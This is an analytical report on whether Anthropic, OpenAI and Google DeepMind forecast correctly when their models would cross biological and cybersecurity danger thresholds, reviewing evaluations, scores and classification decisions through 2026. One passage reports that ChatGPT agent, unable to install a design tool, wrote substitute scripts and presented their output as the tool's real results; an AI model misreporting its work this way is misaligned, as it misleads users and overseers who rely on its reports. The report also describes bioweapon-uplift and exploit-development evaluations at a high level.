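The forecast was right that Anthropic's next top model would be too capable for the company to clear with the tests it had. This was a prediction about capability, because a weaker model, such as Sonnet 4, could still pass. It was also fairly safe, because the February tests had already left little room for a more capable model to pass, and "substantial probability" would have been compatible with the opposite result. The tests did not establish whether Opus 4 could significantly help a person with basic scientific training make and use a weapon.

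### Did later models settle the question?

The Claude models that followed in 2025 do not settle the question either. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 under ASL-3, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 under ASL-2. If the original forecast referred to the next Sonnet, ASL-3 safeguards arrived one version later than that.

After releasing Opus 4, Anthropic required ASL-3 for every model with similar or greater general capabilities, which it judged by comparing scores on automated tests. The newer models' classifications are therefore not independent findings that they had crossed the threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic had left open returning Opus 4 to ASL-2 if further tests cleared it. Instead, it used Opus 4 as the standard for later models without having determined whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold.

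Anthropic also stopped running uplift trials, its most informative test, on its strongest models. It reserved these expensive trials for models below the frontier, where the choice between ASL-2 and ASL-3 was still in doubt. This is a sensible way to save effort if the only question is which safeguards to apply, because a more capable model will get ASL-3 anyway. But the trials then can't show whether the newer models exceed the 2.8 limit. For Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model in February 2026, Anthropic still cited the 2.53 result from Opus 4.

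The automated scores kept rising. On the two virology tasks, the best results among the ASL-3 models were 89 per cent, from Sonnet 4.5, and 91 per cent, from Opus 4.6. Both are above the 80 per cent line, which Opus 4 had passed on only one task. Opus 4.6 also exceeded the human baseline on all four parts of LAB-Bench. These results make it more likely that some Claude model has the CBRN-3 capability, but they do not show that Opus 4 had it in May 2025, and computer-based exercises do not test laboratory work.

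Anthropic was still very unsure how dangerous Opus 4 and its stronger successors were. It did not know enough about who the attackers might be or how skilled they were, and it could test only harmless substitutes for the dangerous tasks. Experts also disagreed about how much tacit knowledge mattered, meaning practical skill that is hard to learn from text. Anthropic had named this disagreement when it issued the warning in February 2025, and by May it had funded longer studies of tacit knowledge and laboratory skill. Nine months later, the disagreement was still one of its reasons for not knowing whether Opus 4 was dangerous.

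## Did OpenAI's models reach High biological capability when it said they would?

Between February and June 2025, OpenAI forecast three times that its models would reach its High threshold in biology. On 17 July it began treating a new product, ChatGPT agent, as High, 142 days after the first forecast and 29 days after the last. It did this as a precaution and had not shown that the model had the capability the threshold describes. A year later, it was still calling the classification of its newest models a precaution.

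### The three forecasts

OpenAI made the first forecast on 25 February, in the system card for deep research, a ChatGPT feature that searches the web in many steps and writes up what it finds. OpenAI wrote that "several" of its biology tests put its models on the cusp of High, and that it expected "current trends of rapidly increasing capability to continue". It did not identify those tests or say what score would mean a model had reached High. It rated the deep research model Medium for biological and chemical risk because the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat. Experts who had used the model a little judged that the average novice "would not be fully enabled" by it, so OpenAI was extrapolating from results below the threshold.

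In mid-April, about seven weeks later, OpenAI released o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and the smaller o4-mini. Its Safety Advisory Group found that both were below the High threshold. In the models' system card, the company still repeated its February forecast almost word for word, including the phrase "in the near future".

OpenAI made the third forecast, about its "upcoming AI models", on 18 June. Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of safety systems, was a little more specific in an interview for Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent*. He expected "some of the successors of our o3" to reach the High level. He named a line of models but still gave no date, and his forecast could be correct even if any one successor fell short.

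### The tests behind the forecasts

OpenAI based its biology ratings mainly on written tests of the knowledge a novice would lack. It believed that a major obstacle for novices was a lack of practical laboratory skill, especially in working out why an experiment had failed.

In the protocol troubleshooting test, a model reads a published laboratory procedure to which the testers have added a serious error, along with a description of what happened when someone followed it. The model then has to explain how to fix the procedure. The test has 108 questions. OpenAI also gave it to 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience. Their median score was 42 per cent and their consensus score was 54 per cent.

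The tacit knowledge test is multiple choice. OpenAI wrote it with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous pathogens, and chose questions whose answers are obscure to anyone who has not done the work. Because the questions are unpublished, a model cannot look up the answers. An expert at the 80th percentile scored 63 per cent, and the experts' most common answer to each question would together have scored 80 per cent.

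Gryphon also helped write the long-form biorisk questions, which cover five stages, from the initial idea for a weapon to its release. Another AI model marks the answers. OpenAI published no expert baseline for this test and mainly reported whether a model scored above 20 per cent at every stage. By February it considered the test nearly saturated, meaning that models already scored too high for it to show much further progress. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risk, supplied a separate set of 350 questions, some with images, about failed virology experiments.

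| Test | Human baseline | Deep research, February | o3, April | ChatGPT agent, July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol troubleshooting | 42% median, 54% consensus | 28% | 43%, later revised down | Highest of any model, but below 42% |
| Tacit knowledge | 63% at the 80th percentile, 80% consensus | 72% | Between 63% and 80% | Between 63% and 80% |
| Long-form biorisk questions | None published | Above 20% at every stage | Above 20% at every stage | Above 20% at every stage |
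| Virology troubleshooting | 40% average | 62% | Above 40% | Above 40%, no better than earlier models |

The rise on the protocol test, from 28 to 43 per cent in seven weeks, is not clear evidence of the fast progress that OpenAI had predicted. The 28 per cent came from the released version of deep research, and the 43 per cent from a "helpful-only" version of o3, which rarely refuses requests. Some of o3's score also came from contamination, which happens when a model with web access finds material that gives away the answers. The original score beat the experts' median by only about one question in 108, and OpenAI lowered it to below the median after removing more of the contamination.

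Results on the other tests changed little. No model reached the 80 per cent consensus score on tacit knowledge in February, April or July. On the virology questions, even GPT-4o, a much weaker model from 2024, scored above the human average, so beating that average was not evidence that a model was near High.

These results justified OpenAI in saying that its models had extensive knowledge of laboratory work and that it had reason to worry about the next ones. They were weaker support for a forecast that a model would soon reach High capability, because the tests were written exercises, the baselines came from experts rather than from novices using a model, and most of the scores were not rising.

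### The decision in July

ChatGPT agent, which belonged to the same model family as o3, could research the web as deep research did, and could also operate a browser, run code and use other software. When OpenAI classified it as High, the company cited an "incremental improvement" over models that were already close to the threshold. "Considered in isolation, each recent increase in capability may appear minor," OpenAI wrote, but it believed such steps could together take a model across the threshold.

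This reasoning addresses a weakness in testing one model at a time. A developer that only compares each model with the last can find no large increase in danger each time and still end up with a very dangerous model. The drawback is that no particular result explains why OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High capability but not o3.

SecureBio, an outside tester, judged the agent to be better than o3 at tasks that required finding and combining many sources, and roughly as capable on other tasks. On ten very hard questions that required a thorough search of the literature, the agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5 over ten runs. But SecureBio had chosen questions that o3 usually got wrong, so another model no more skilled than o3 might also have scored higher on them. Like o3, the agent failed the hard virology questions SecureBio gave it. It did worse than o3 on two other sets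 of questions because the product changed during testing and began answering after a single short burst of reasoning.

SecureBio also tested the agent on tasks that required it to take actions. The agent designed DNA fragments almost perfectly. It made partial progress on a task about obtaining a pathogen despite controls, where it got past an error that had usually stopped earlier models. When it could not install a biological design tool, it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the tool's real results.

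Seven biosafety and biosecurity experts each spent three to five hours with a helpful-only version of the model. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10 on average, and found its answers close to expert level when it did not have to operate software. Their findings are mixed evidence on whether the model reached the High threshold, which concerns novices. They thought it could considerably help graduate students and researchers from other fields, but that a less experienced user would still need laboratory skills and judgement. Some of the model's mistakes could waste months of work and thousands of dollars, even for a semi-experienced person.

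OpenAI also ran an experiment with novices, but the results were inconclusive. People with backgrounds in science or engineering, but not biology, took one-hour quizzes about producing two biological agents. With ordinary internet resources they averaged 44.7 per cent (±4.3) on abrin, a plant toxin, and 37.8 per cent (±7.4) on anthrax. With ChatGPT agent they averaged 50.5 per cent (±7.9) and 36.9 per cent (±9.7). OpenAI had designed the study to detect a large effect and found none.

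This result does not show that the agent was below High. The threshold concerns what the model could do without safeguards, but the participants used a version of the product with safeguards switched on, because the test was meant to check whether novices could get dangerous help from it. A low score could mean that the model lacked the necessary knowledge, that the safeguards worked, or that an hour was too short.

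### GPT-5 and the reason for readiness

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, three weeks after ChatGPT agent and 50 days after the June forecast. It treated gpt-5-thinking, the version that reasons at length, as High, again without "definitive evidence". OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) lists gpt-5-thinking as the successor to o3, so it is the model that fits Heidecke's forecast most exactly.

OpenAI gave a different explanation in August, writing that gpt-5-thinking "remains on the cusp" of the High capability and that it was classifying the model as High "primarily to ensure organizational readiness for future updates". By the company's own account, the model had probably not reached the threshold. OpenAI had also used "on the cusp" in February, for a model it rated Medium.

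SecureBio found gpt-5-thinking about as capable as o3 overall, slightly weaker on some tests and slightly stronger on others. On a long exercise in designing virology plasmids, which are small rings of DNA, the helpful-only versions of o3 and gpt-5-thinking scored 0.830 and 0.825. OpenAI's own tests gave similar results. o3 still had the best score on tacit knowledge, ChatGPT agent had the best on protocol troubleshooting, and gpt-5-thinking led o3 by one percentage point on a new test called TroubleshootingBench. Scientists wrote that test from procedures they had used themselves, so that models could not find the answers online.

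### Does o3 count against "near future"?

The February forecast was about OpenAI's "models" rather than its next model, so it was not proved wrong when o3 stayed below High. Deep research already ran on an early version of o3, so the April finding was closer to a second look at the same generation than a test of the next one. A wait of 142 days also fits an ordinary understanding of "the near future".

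Still, a reader in February could reasonably have taken "on the cusp" to mean that OpenAI's next major release would cross the threshold, which it didn't. OpenAI lost nothing from this miss because it could repeat the forecast in April, and could have done so again in July if ChatGPT agent had also been below High. The forecast should get a little less credit because of the miss, but it was not a failure.

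The similarity between o3 and its successors is a bigger problem for scoring the forecast. OpenAI placed o3 below High in April and gpt-5-thinking at High in August, although SecureBio found hardly any difference between them in biology. If gpt-5-thinking was close enough to the threshold to justify the classification, o3 probably was too. OpenAI could at least cite better research and some new skills with tools for ChatGPT agent, but by the time it classified gpt-5-thinking, the main change since April was in what it was willing to treat as High.

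That change may well have been sensible, and by June OpenAI had already put early versions of the stronger safeguards on o3. But it means that when the forecast came true depended heavily on when OpenAI chose to change the label. With the same test results, OpenAI could have defended a date in April or one after August.

### What OpenAI could have known in June

OpenAI probably knew how its next models would perform when it made the June forecast, because it was already testing its models during training. If it didn't know, the forecast is the most impressive of the three.

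The testing schedule also suggests that at least one of the models existed by 18 June. FAR.AI, a research organisation that looked for ways around the safeguards, spent 40 hours over two weeks testing ChatGPT agent before its release, so it must have had access by early July. The British government's AI Security Institute went through four rounds of finding weaknesses and waiting for fixes, first with o3 and then with early versions of the agent. OpenAI ran its novice quizzes in two waves and hired contractors for the second. The company would have had difficulty fitting all of this into the 29 days between 18 June and the release if it had only started building the agent after 18 June.

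The same is probably true of GPT-5. SecureBio tested a version of gpt-5-thinking dated 13 July, and a Microsoft team spent several weeks attacking successive versions before the August release. Heidecke's phrase "some of the successors" also seems to describe models OpenAI was already working on. None of this proves that OpenAI had biology scores for either model when it published the forecast, and the company has not said when it first had them.

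Even if OpenAI did have the scores, they could not have shown that a model had crossed the threshold, because the final results did not show that either. The remaining uncertainty in June was whether the Safety Advisory Group would recommend treating a slightly better model as High, and whether the company's leaders would agree. OpenAI could predict those decisions much more easily than the abilities of a model it had not trained. The June post therefore reads more like advance notice of a probable decision than a forecast about an unknown model.

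The February forecast is a better test of foresight because OpenAI made it almost five months ahead, before finishing o3, when it had much less information about the outcome.

### Has OpenAI since found that a model is High?

OpenAI kept classifying new models as High without clearly stating that any of them had the capability. GPT-5.5 Instant was the first of its faster chat models to receive the classification. In July 2026 OpenAI classified all three sizes of GPT-5.6 as High, and in August it did the same for updated versions of two of them. In each case it wrote that it was "treating" the models as High.

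OpenAI came closest to a positive finding with GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a version of GPT-5.5 with extra training in the life sciences, which it offers only to approved organisations. In the introduction to the *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), published on 3 June, OpenAI states that the model's biological and chemical evaluations "met our threshold for High capability". This could mean that the model can help a novice make a weapon, or only that it passed the scores OpenAI had set as warning signs. The body of the card favours the weaker meaning, because OpenAI writes there of "treating this launch as High", as it had done for GPT-5.5.

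OpenAI was clearer five weeks later. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), it concluded from its tests that the models should be "precautionarily treated as High". The models passed the indicative thresholds on three of four tests:

| Test | Indicative threshold | Best GPT-5.6 score |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, harder version | 31% | 55.5% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 84.1%, counting refusals as correct |
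| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.0% |
| Protocol troubleshooting | 54% | 43.5% |

These passes are weaker evidence than they look. The harder version of the virology test requires a model to select every true statement and no false ones. SecureBio measured o3 at 42 per cent on this version in 2025, well above the 31 per cent threshold, yet OpenAI had rated o3 below High. The tacit knowledge result depends on how OpenAI counts refusals. An earlier model, GPT-5.4, scored 65 per cent when refusals counted as wrong and 83.8 per cent when they counted as right. OpenAI chose to count them as right to avoid underestimating its models. That makes sense for a safety test, but it cannot show that a model knew the answers it withheld. OpenAI also thought that two of the three tests might be saturated.

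The best GPT-5.6 model scored about the same on protocol troubleshooting as o3 had before OpenAI corrected for contamination. That score was just above the experts' median but more than ten points short of the threshold.

SecureBio's results are better evidence that capability rose in the year after GPT-5. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three models, are the best from several configurations, so they may overstate its capability somewhat.

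| SecureBio test | Human experts | o3 | gpt-5-thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 22.6% | 42.0% | 41.4% | 53.5% |
| Human pathogens | 30.8% | 58.3% | 53.7% | 68.4% |
| Molecular biology | 32.4% | 49.2% | 48.0% | 60.0% |
| World-class biology | Not given | 44.1% | 47.6% | 68.3% |

GPT-5.6 Sol beat gpt-5-thinking by at least 12 points on every test, whereas gpt-5-thinking had scored almost the same as o3. If OpenAI's models actually reached High capability between February 2025 and July 2026, these scores make a date after August 2025 more plausible than the official date of July 2025. The scores can't confirm that the models reached it at all, because the tests measure only knowledge.

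Uplift studies in real laboratories could settle the question. OpenAI was investing in such studies in June 2025. By July 2026 it had taken some of their results into account, and it wrote that further studies "may ultimately change this conclusion". The conclusion could change in either direction, so OpenAI had left open the possibility that its models had never reached High.

OpenAI makes firmer findings in other areas. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) states that the model "meets our Critical threshold" for cybersecurity. Testers can let a model attack real software in a closed environment and see whether it succeeds, but they have no equally direct test for biological weapons.

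## How well did OpenAI foresee its cybersecurity thresholds?

In November 2025, OpenAI forecast that its models would soon reach the High threshold in cybersecurity, and 79 days later it began treating a model as High. It reached the next threshold, Critical, more abruptly. On 9 July 2026, OpenAI concluded that its newest models had not reached Critical, but on 1 September it found that GPT-6 Astra had.

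### The forecasts of High

OpenAI made the first forecast on 18 November 2025, in the *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card*. The model, which specialises in long programming tasks, was "very capable" in cybersecurity but below the High threshold. OpenAI expected its models to cross that threshold "in the near future". It introduced the forecast with the same phrase about rapidly increasing capability that it had used for biology nine months earlier, and again gave no probability and did not say which model it meant.

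The next statement is harder to classify. On 10 December, OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) that it was planning "as though each new model could reach" High. This is a planning assumption, and a company can sensibly plan for something it considers unlikely. But after describing a steep rise in test scores, OpenAI also wrote that it expected its models to "continue on this trajectory". The headline of Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) presented the assumption as a likelihood. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, a short Bloomberg item, stayed closer to the original wording by reporting that the company was "assuming" it.

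The post also described High in new terms. A model would count as High if it could either build working remote attacks on well-protected systems using zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) or meaningfully help attackers with complicated intrusions designed to stay hidden. The first criterion comes close to OpenAI's definition of Critical, while the second requires only that the model help an attacker. Readers could therefore have formed quite different ideas of what OpenAI was preparing for.

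Eight days later OpenAI released GPT-5.2-Codex, which was also below High. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) repeated the November forecast word for word.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the last statement on 23 January 2026. VOI's *OpenAI Prepares a Series of Codex Updates and Cyber Security Reinforcement* (2026) reproduces his post, in which he wrote that OpenAI would reach High "soon" and had been getting ready for it. He also promised a month of launches for Codex, the company's programming product, starting the following week. The Decoder's *OpenAI's upcoming Codex update will hit the company's "High" cybersecurity risk level* connected the two, reporting that the Codex updates would take OpenAI to High. OpenAI reached High on 5 February with the release of GPT-5.3-Codex.

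| Date | Statement | Days before 5 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November 2025 | Expects models to cross High "in the near future" | 79 |
| 10 December 2025 | Plans as though each new model could reach High | 57 |
| 18 December 2025 | Repeats the November forecast | 49 |
| 23 January 2026 | Altman: OpenAI will reach High "soon" | 13 |

The November forecast is the best test of foresight, because OpenAI made it earliest and released another model rated below High before the forecast came true. Altman's statement is closer to an announcement. Outside testers examined a near-final version of GPT-5.3-Codex before its release, and OpenAI had spent months building the safeguards. Altman could also make the final decision on the classification, so he was partly predicting his own decision.

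### What the November forecast rested on

OpenAI had studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm through the kinds of attack its High threshold covers. It concluded that each had required three skills: finding advanced flaws, carrying out a whole attack, and doing so consistently. It used one test for each skill.

In capture-the-flag contests, a model has to break into a program to recover a hidden piece of text. OpenAI used professional-level contests and gave the model 12 chances at each. CVE-Bench measures how consistently a model can find flaws in real web applications without seeing their source code, using its average success rate over three runs. Cyber Range tests whether a model can carry out whole attacks on simulated networks, and a model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 attempts.

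OpenAI set a pass mark, which it called a "canary threshold", on each of the three tests. A model with High capability would have to pass all three, but passing them did not prove that a model had reached that level. The simulated networks had no defenders who might notice and interrupt an attack, and CVE-Bench covered only web applications.

| Test | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November | GPT-5.2-Codex, December | GPT-5.3-Codex, February |
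|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag | 76%, below the pass mark | Best score so far | Same as GPT-5.2-Codex |
| CVE-Bench | Below the pass mark | 87%, below the pass mark | 90%, passed |
| Cyber Range, February version | 9 of 15 scenarios | 8 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| OpenAI's decision | Below High | Below High | Treated as High |

When OpenAI made the forecast, its models' scores were rising fast. GPT-5 scored 27 per cent on the capture-the-flag test in August, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 per cent in November. OpenAI had weaker support for its biology forecasts, which it made while most of the relevant scores were flat.

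However, OpenAI attributed much of the increase to a new ability to keep working on a task after filling the context window, the amount of text a model can handle at once. The gain was real, since attackers would benefit from this ability too, but a developer can add it only once, so the increase was not a steady trend. GPT-5.2-Codex then improved only incrementally on CVE-Bench and passed one fewer Cyber Range scenario than its predecessor.

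Outside tests in November did not show the same jump. Irregular, a company that tests what AI models can do in cyberattacks, found GPT-5.1-Codex-Max about as capable as GPT-5 or slightly weaker. The new model solved 9 of 17 medium challenges and none of the 6 hard ones, while GPT-5 had solved 11 medium challenges and 1 hard one. Irregular concluded that the model would give a moderately skilled attacker only limited help. It may have underestimated the model, because it had little time to experiment with the model's ability to work across several context windows. Still, Irregular's results alone would have given a forecaster little reason to expect High within three months.

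### The decision in February

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three tests. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached High but could not rule it out. The High classification was precautionary, like the one in biology.

In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), Altman called GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity". By that account, the forecast came true in full, but the system card supports only the claim that OpenAI could no longer show that a model was below the threshold.

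The margin on one of the tests, CVE-Bench, was small. GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87 per cent and failed for lack of consistency, while GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90 per cent and passed. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the difference is about three successes in 102 attempts. With slightly different luck, GPT-5.2-Codex might have passed in December, or GPT-5.3-Codex might have failed in February.

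The Cyber Range results are better evidence that the new model was more capable. It passed four more scenarios than GPT-5.2-Codex, including one that earlier models had passed only when OpenAI gave them part of the answer. In two scenarios it found and exploited unintended weaknesses in the test environment. It still failed three scenarios, including one that required it to avoid detection.

Irregular again found a smaller difference. The table gives average success rates from its February tests, which also included GPT-5.2 Thinking, a general-purpose model that OpenAI had not treated as High.

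| Irregular's challenges | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks | 100% | 68% | 86% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 80% | 75% | 72% |
| Avoiding detection | 53% | 52% | 53% |

GPT-5.2 Thinking did at least as well as GPT-5.3-Codex on all three. Irregular did not run all the models with the same supporting software, which may explain part of the gap. GPT-5.3-Codex also failed every challenge in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of long, multi-stage attacks.

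As in biology, outside testers found little difference between models on either side of the High threshold. But OpenAI had less freedom here to choose when to classify a model as High. It had described the three tests in November, had twice kept models below High because they didn't meet the requirements, and changed the classification when a model passed. OpenAI set the pass marks itself and kept adding scenarios to Cyber Range, but this is still a more disciplined way to resolve a forecast than classifying a model as High to prepare the organisation for later ones.

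### When did a model actually reach High?

A month later, OpenAI still could not say whether its models had reached the High threshold. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published on 5 March, reported that OpenAI was treating GPT-5.4 Thinking as High for the same reason as GPT-5.3-Codex. The new model did slightly worse than GPT-5.3-Codex on CVE-Bench and passed 11 Cyber Range scenarios, compared with 12 for GPT-5.3-Codex. In Irregular's tests, however, it solved 5 of the 11 CyScenarioBench challenges.

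OpenAI was more confident by 9 July, when it released the three GPT-5.6 models. It wrote that the two smaller models, Terra and Luna, "do reach our High threshold", and that its research tests were important evidence that the largest, Sol, had High capability. Irregular reported that Sol found serious, previously unknown flaws in a widely used database system and in a common mobile operating system. This fits the part of the High definition about finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice.

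The evidence was weaker for the other part, which concerns automated attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. The British government's AI Security Institute tested Sol on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Sol completed it in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. The institute concluded that Sol could attack at least small company networks with weak security if it already had access to them and someone directed it to.

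The November 2025 forecast came 79 days before the precautionary classification and at most 233 days, counting to the GPT-5.6 release, before OpenAI had a model that it was willing to say had the capability. Either lead time fits an ordinary understanding of "the near future", so the forecast counts as correct even if the precautionary classification is not counted.

### What OpenAI wrote about Critical before August

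A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a complete, novel attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

OpenAI's March assessment of GPT-5.4's cybersecurity capabilities compared the model only with the High threshold and made no forecast about Critical. In July, OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol against the Critical threshold by having it try to find and exploit flaws in widely used, well-defended software, including web browsers. Sol worked for days at a time and found promising leads but never produced a complete working attack. OpenAI took this as evidence that Sol was below Critical.

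OpenAI also explained what Sol lacked. The model could search widely, but it was poor at judging which leads to pursue and at turning a crash into something an attacker could use. This explanation could have supported a forecast, since it identified what a later model would need to do better. OpenAI instead warned more generally that defenders had an opportunity that "may narrow as offensive capabilities improve". It did not say when this might happen, and the sentence did not mention the Critical threshold.

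Irregular's July results did not suggest that the Critical threshold was close either. Irregular found Sol "on-par or slightly stronger" than GPT-5.5. On FrontierCyber, its test of finding and exploiting unknown flaws in current software and hardware, Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges, and GPT-5.5 had solved 11 of 205. Neither model solved any in the hardest category, Elite.

It is unclear what OpenAI knew about Astra by then. It may already have had strong results for an early version and chosen not to mention them in a report about other models. Otherwise, the July assessment may reflect what OpenAI believed at the time.

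### Why the August statement was not a forecast

On 7 August, 29 days after ruling out Critical for Sol, OpenAI published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company wrote that it had concluded "last night", from tests "over the past few days" and experts' assessments, that it could not rule out Critical for an upcoming model called Astra.

OpenAI had already built and tested the "upcoming" Astra, though the public could not use it yet. Its statement described what Astra could do at that point, and the remaining uncertainty was about what more tests would show. In June 2025, by contrast, OpenAI had written that it expected unnamed future models to reach High in biology.

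OpenAI later made the statement sound more like a forecast. On 1 September it referred to its "earlier assessment that Astra might reach a critical level", which suggests a future event, although the earlier wording, "cannot rule out", described the present.

If the August statement counts as a forecast, its lead time was 25 days. It came true, and it was more specific than any of the statements about High because it named both the model and the threshold. But it gave no warning before the model existed. Such early warning matters more for Critical than for High, because Critical requires safeguards during development too. OpenAI paused the parts of its work on Astra that did not yet meet the new security requirements, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reported the same day.

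### The evidence that Astra was Critical

On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it believed Astra "meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold", wording that was no longer precautionary. It released the model two days later.

ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and measures how far it gets towards a working attack on each. Astra scored 100 per cent, even when OpenAI allowed it the least reasoning. This is its most striking score but the least useful, because the flaws were already public and Astra could have seen solutions in its training data. OpenAI describes one task in which the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that instead.

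OpenAI therefore built its own version from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after the period covered by Astra's training data. Astra still succeeded much more often than Sol and used far less text. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported, which it could not have remembered. The new version removes most of the concern about contamination, but it does not settle whether Astra was Critical, because the model started from flaws that other people had found, and the definition requires it to find them itself.

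The tests led by OpenAI's experts came closest to the definition. The experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and some standard research tools, and asked it to break into widely used software, including a web browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised the work for safety and checked the results, but were not allowed to contribute ideas or direct the research. Astra could run up to 64 helper agents at once.

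After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on the browser. The experts then found that the copy they had supplied lacked some of the public version's protections. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the public version, which it did in another 12 hours. Astra also found several previously unknown flaws in the operating system and had a working attack on it within 12 hours. OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's makers and withheld the names of the products.

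The second request to Astra was a small human intervention, since the experts pointed out that the first target was too easy. But they did not tell the model how to solve the harder version, so this only slightly weakens the result.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: breaking out of restricted software | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Analysing programs without source code, best of four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |
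| Irregular: FrontierCyber | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Irregular: Elite challenges in FrontierCyber | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Irregular: CyScenarioBench, solved at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

In July, OpenAI used a test to rule out Critical for Sol. It retired that test for Astra and relied on the newer tests and the expert-led work instead. The July and September findings therefore come from different tests, although both involved long attempts to attack real, well-defended software. Given the direct comparisons in the table, the change of tests is unlikely to explain the different outcome.

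### Do Irregular's results fit the finding?

In Irregular's tests, Astra solved 38 per cent of the FrontierCyber challenges, a large improvement on Sol's 15 per cent. Astra's successful attacks used previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. One flaw let an outsider read and change any data in a widely used system. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a target with all its protections in place.

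This appears to contradict OpenAI's finding, because both conditions for Critical refer to hardened systems or targets. The two organisations may have used different targets or meant different things by "hardened". OpenAI also gave Astra web access and many helper agents, while Irregular reported that it worked without public internet access. A model that fails under one set of conditions may succeed under another, and a capability threshold concerns the best it can do.

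The definition also doesn't require a model to defeat every hardened system. A successful attack on the public version of a major browser is strong evidence that a model can defeat some of them, despite Irregular's failures elsewhere.

The "many" requirement is harder to check. OpenAI described complete attacks on only two well-defended targets, one browser and one operating system. Irregular found that Astra could also identify flaws in several other kinds of product, but said these were not fully hardened. A strict reader could say that OpenAI had demonstrated the right kind of capability on too few systems. Because OpenAI withheld the product names, outsiders cannot judge how representative the two targets were or repeat the tests.

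Irregular's results fit a model that has recently crossed the threshold better than one far beyond it. They support OpenAI's claim of a large improvement over Sol, but the claim that Astra could defeat hardened targets depends on OpenAI's own experiments.

OpenAI also had reasons to be careful about making the finding, because it brought stricter requirements and limits on who could use the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities. But a company that sells AI may benefit from announcing that its new model is unusually powerful. By the time OpenAI made the finding, it had also concluded that its safeguards were good enough for release, so calling Astra Critical no longer risked keeping it off the market.

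### Why OpenAI could confirm Critical but not High

The definitions mostly explain why OpenAI could make a positive finding about the higher threshold, Critical, within a month, when it had first treated models as High without such a finding. A model is High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", which is partly a claim about how attackers work and what holds them back. Critical describes what a model itself does. If a model finds an unknown flaw in a well-defended system and builds a working attack without help, observers have seen a large part of what the definition describes.

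A developer can also be more confident that a model has crossed this kind of threshold than that it has not. Sol failed to produce a complete attack in July, but it might have succeeded with more time or better tools. Astra's success is direct evidence that it has the capability.

### From High to Critical in 208 days

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity on 5 February and first found one to be Critical on 1 September, 208 days later. In biology, it started treating models as High in July 2025 and still had not classified one as Critical when it released Astra 413 days later. Anyone using biology as a guide would have expected the move from High to Critical in cybersecurity to take longer than it did.

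The 208-day figure is not a good measure of how fast the capability grew, because it depends on the date of a precautionary label. GPT-5.3-Codex may have been below High in February. If OpenAI's models reached High later in the spring or summer, the gap between the two thresholds was shorter than 208 days.

OpenAI's assessments from March and July give no sign that the company expected to reach Critical within months. Its August statement refers to "last night" and "the past few days", which suggests that the result was recent news inside the company too. But OpenAI wrote the system cards mainly to describe finished models, so they may not reflect what its staff expected. People who worked on Astra may have had a better idea of what was coming, or said so elsewhere.

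Irregular's scores suggest that a forecast would have been possible but difficult. The share of FrontierCyber challenges solved rose about 1.8 times from GPT-5.5 to Sol, and about 2.5 times from Sol to Astra. Someone expecting another 1.8-fold increase would have made a reasonable forecast of about 27 per cent for Astra on the September version of the test, but it scored 38 per cent. Nobody had established what score corresponded to Critical, and even at 38 per cent Irregular had not seen Astra defeat a fully hardened target.

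## What became of the warnings from Google DeepMind and other developers?

Google DeepMind published two warnings in 2025. In May, it wrote that a coming revision of Gemini 2.5 Pro could reach the company's first cybersecurity threshold within a few months. In August, it said it could not rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had already reached its first threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It later concluded that Deep Think had not, and by September 2026 it had not declared that any model had reached either threshold. The cybersecurity warning is the clearest candidate for a developer's forecast about its own models that proved wrong, although Google DeepMind had said only that reaching the threshold was possible.

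### What an alert threshold predicts

Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each critical capability level (CCL) and tries to set it low enough that no model can go from below the threshold to the CCL between two rounds of testing.

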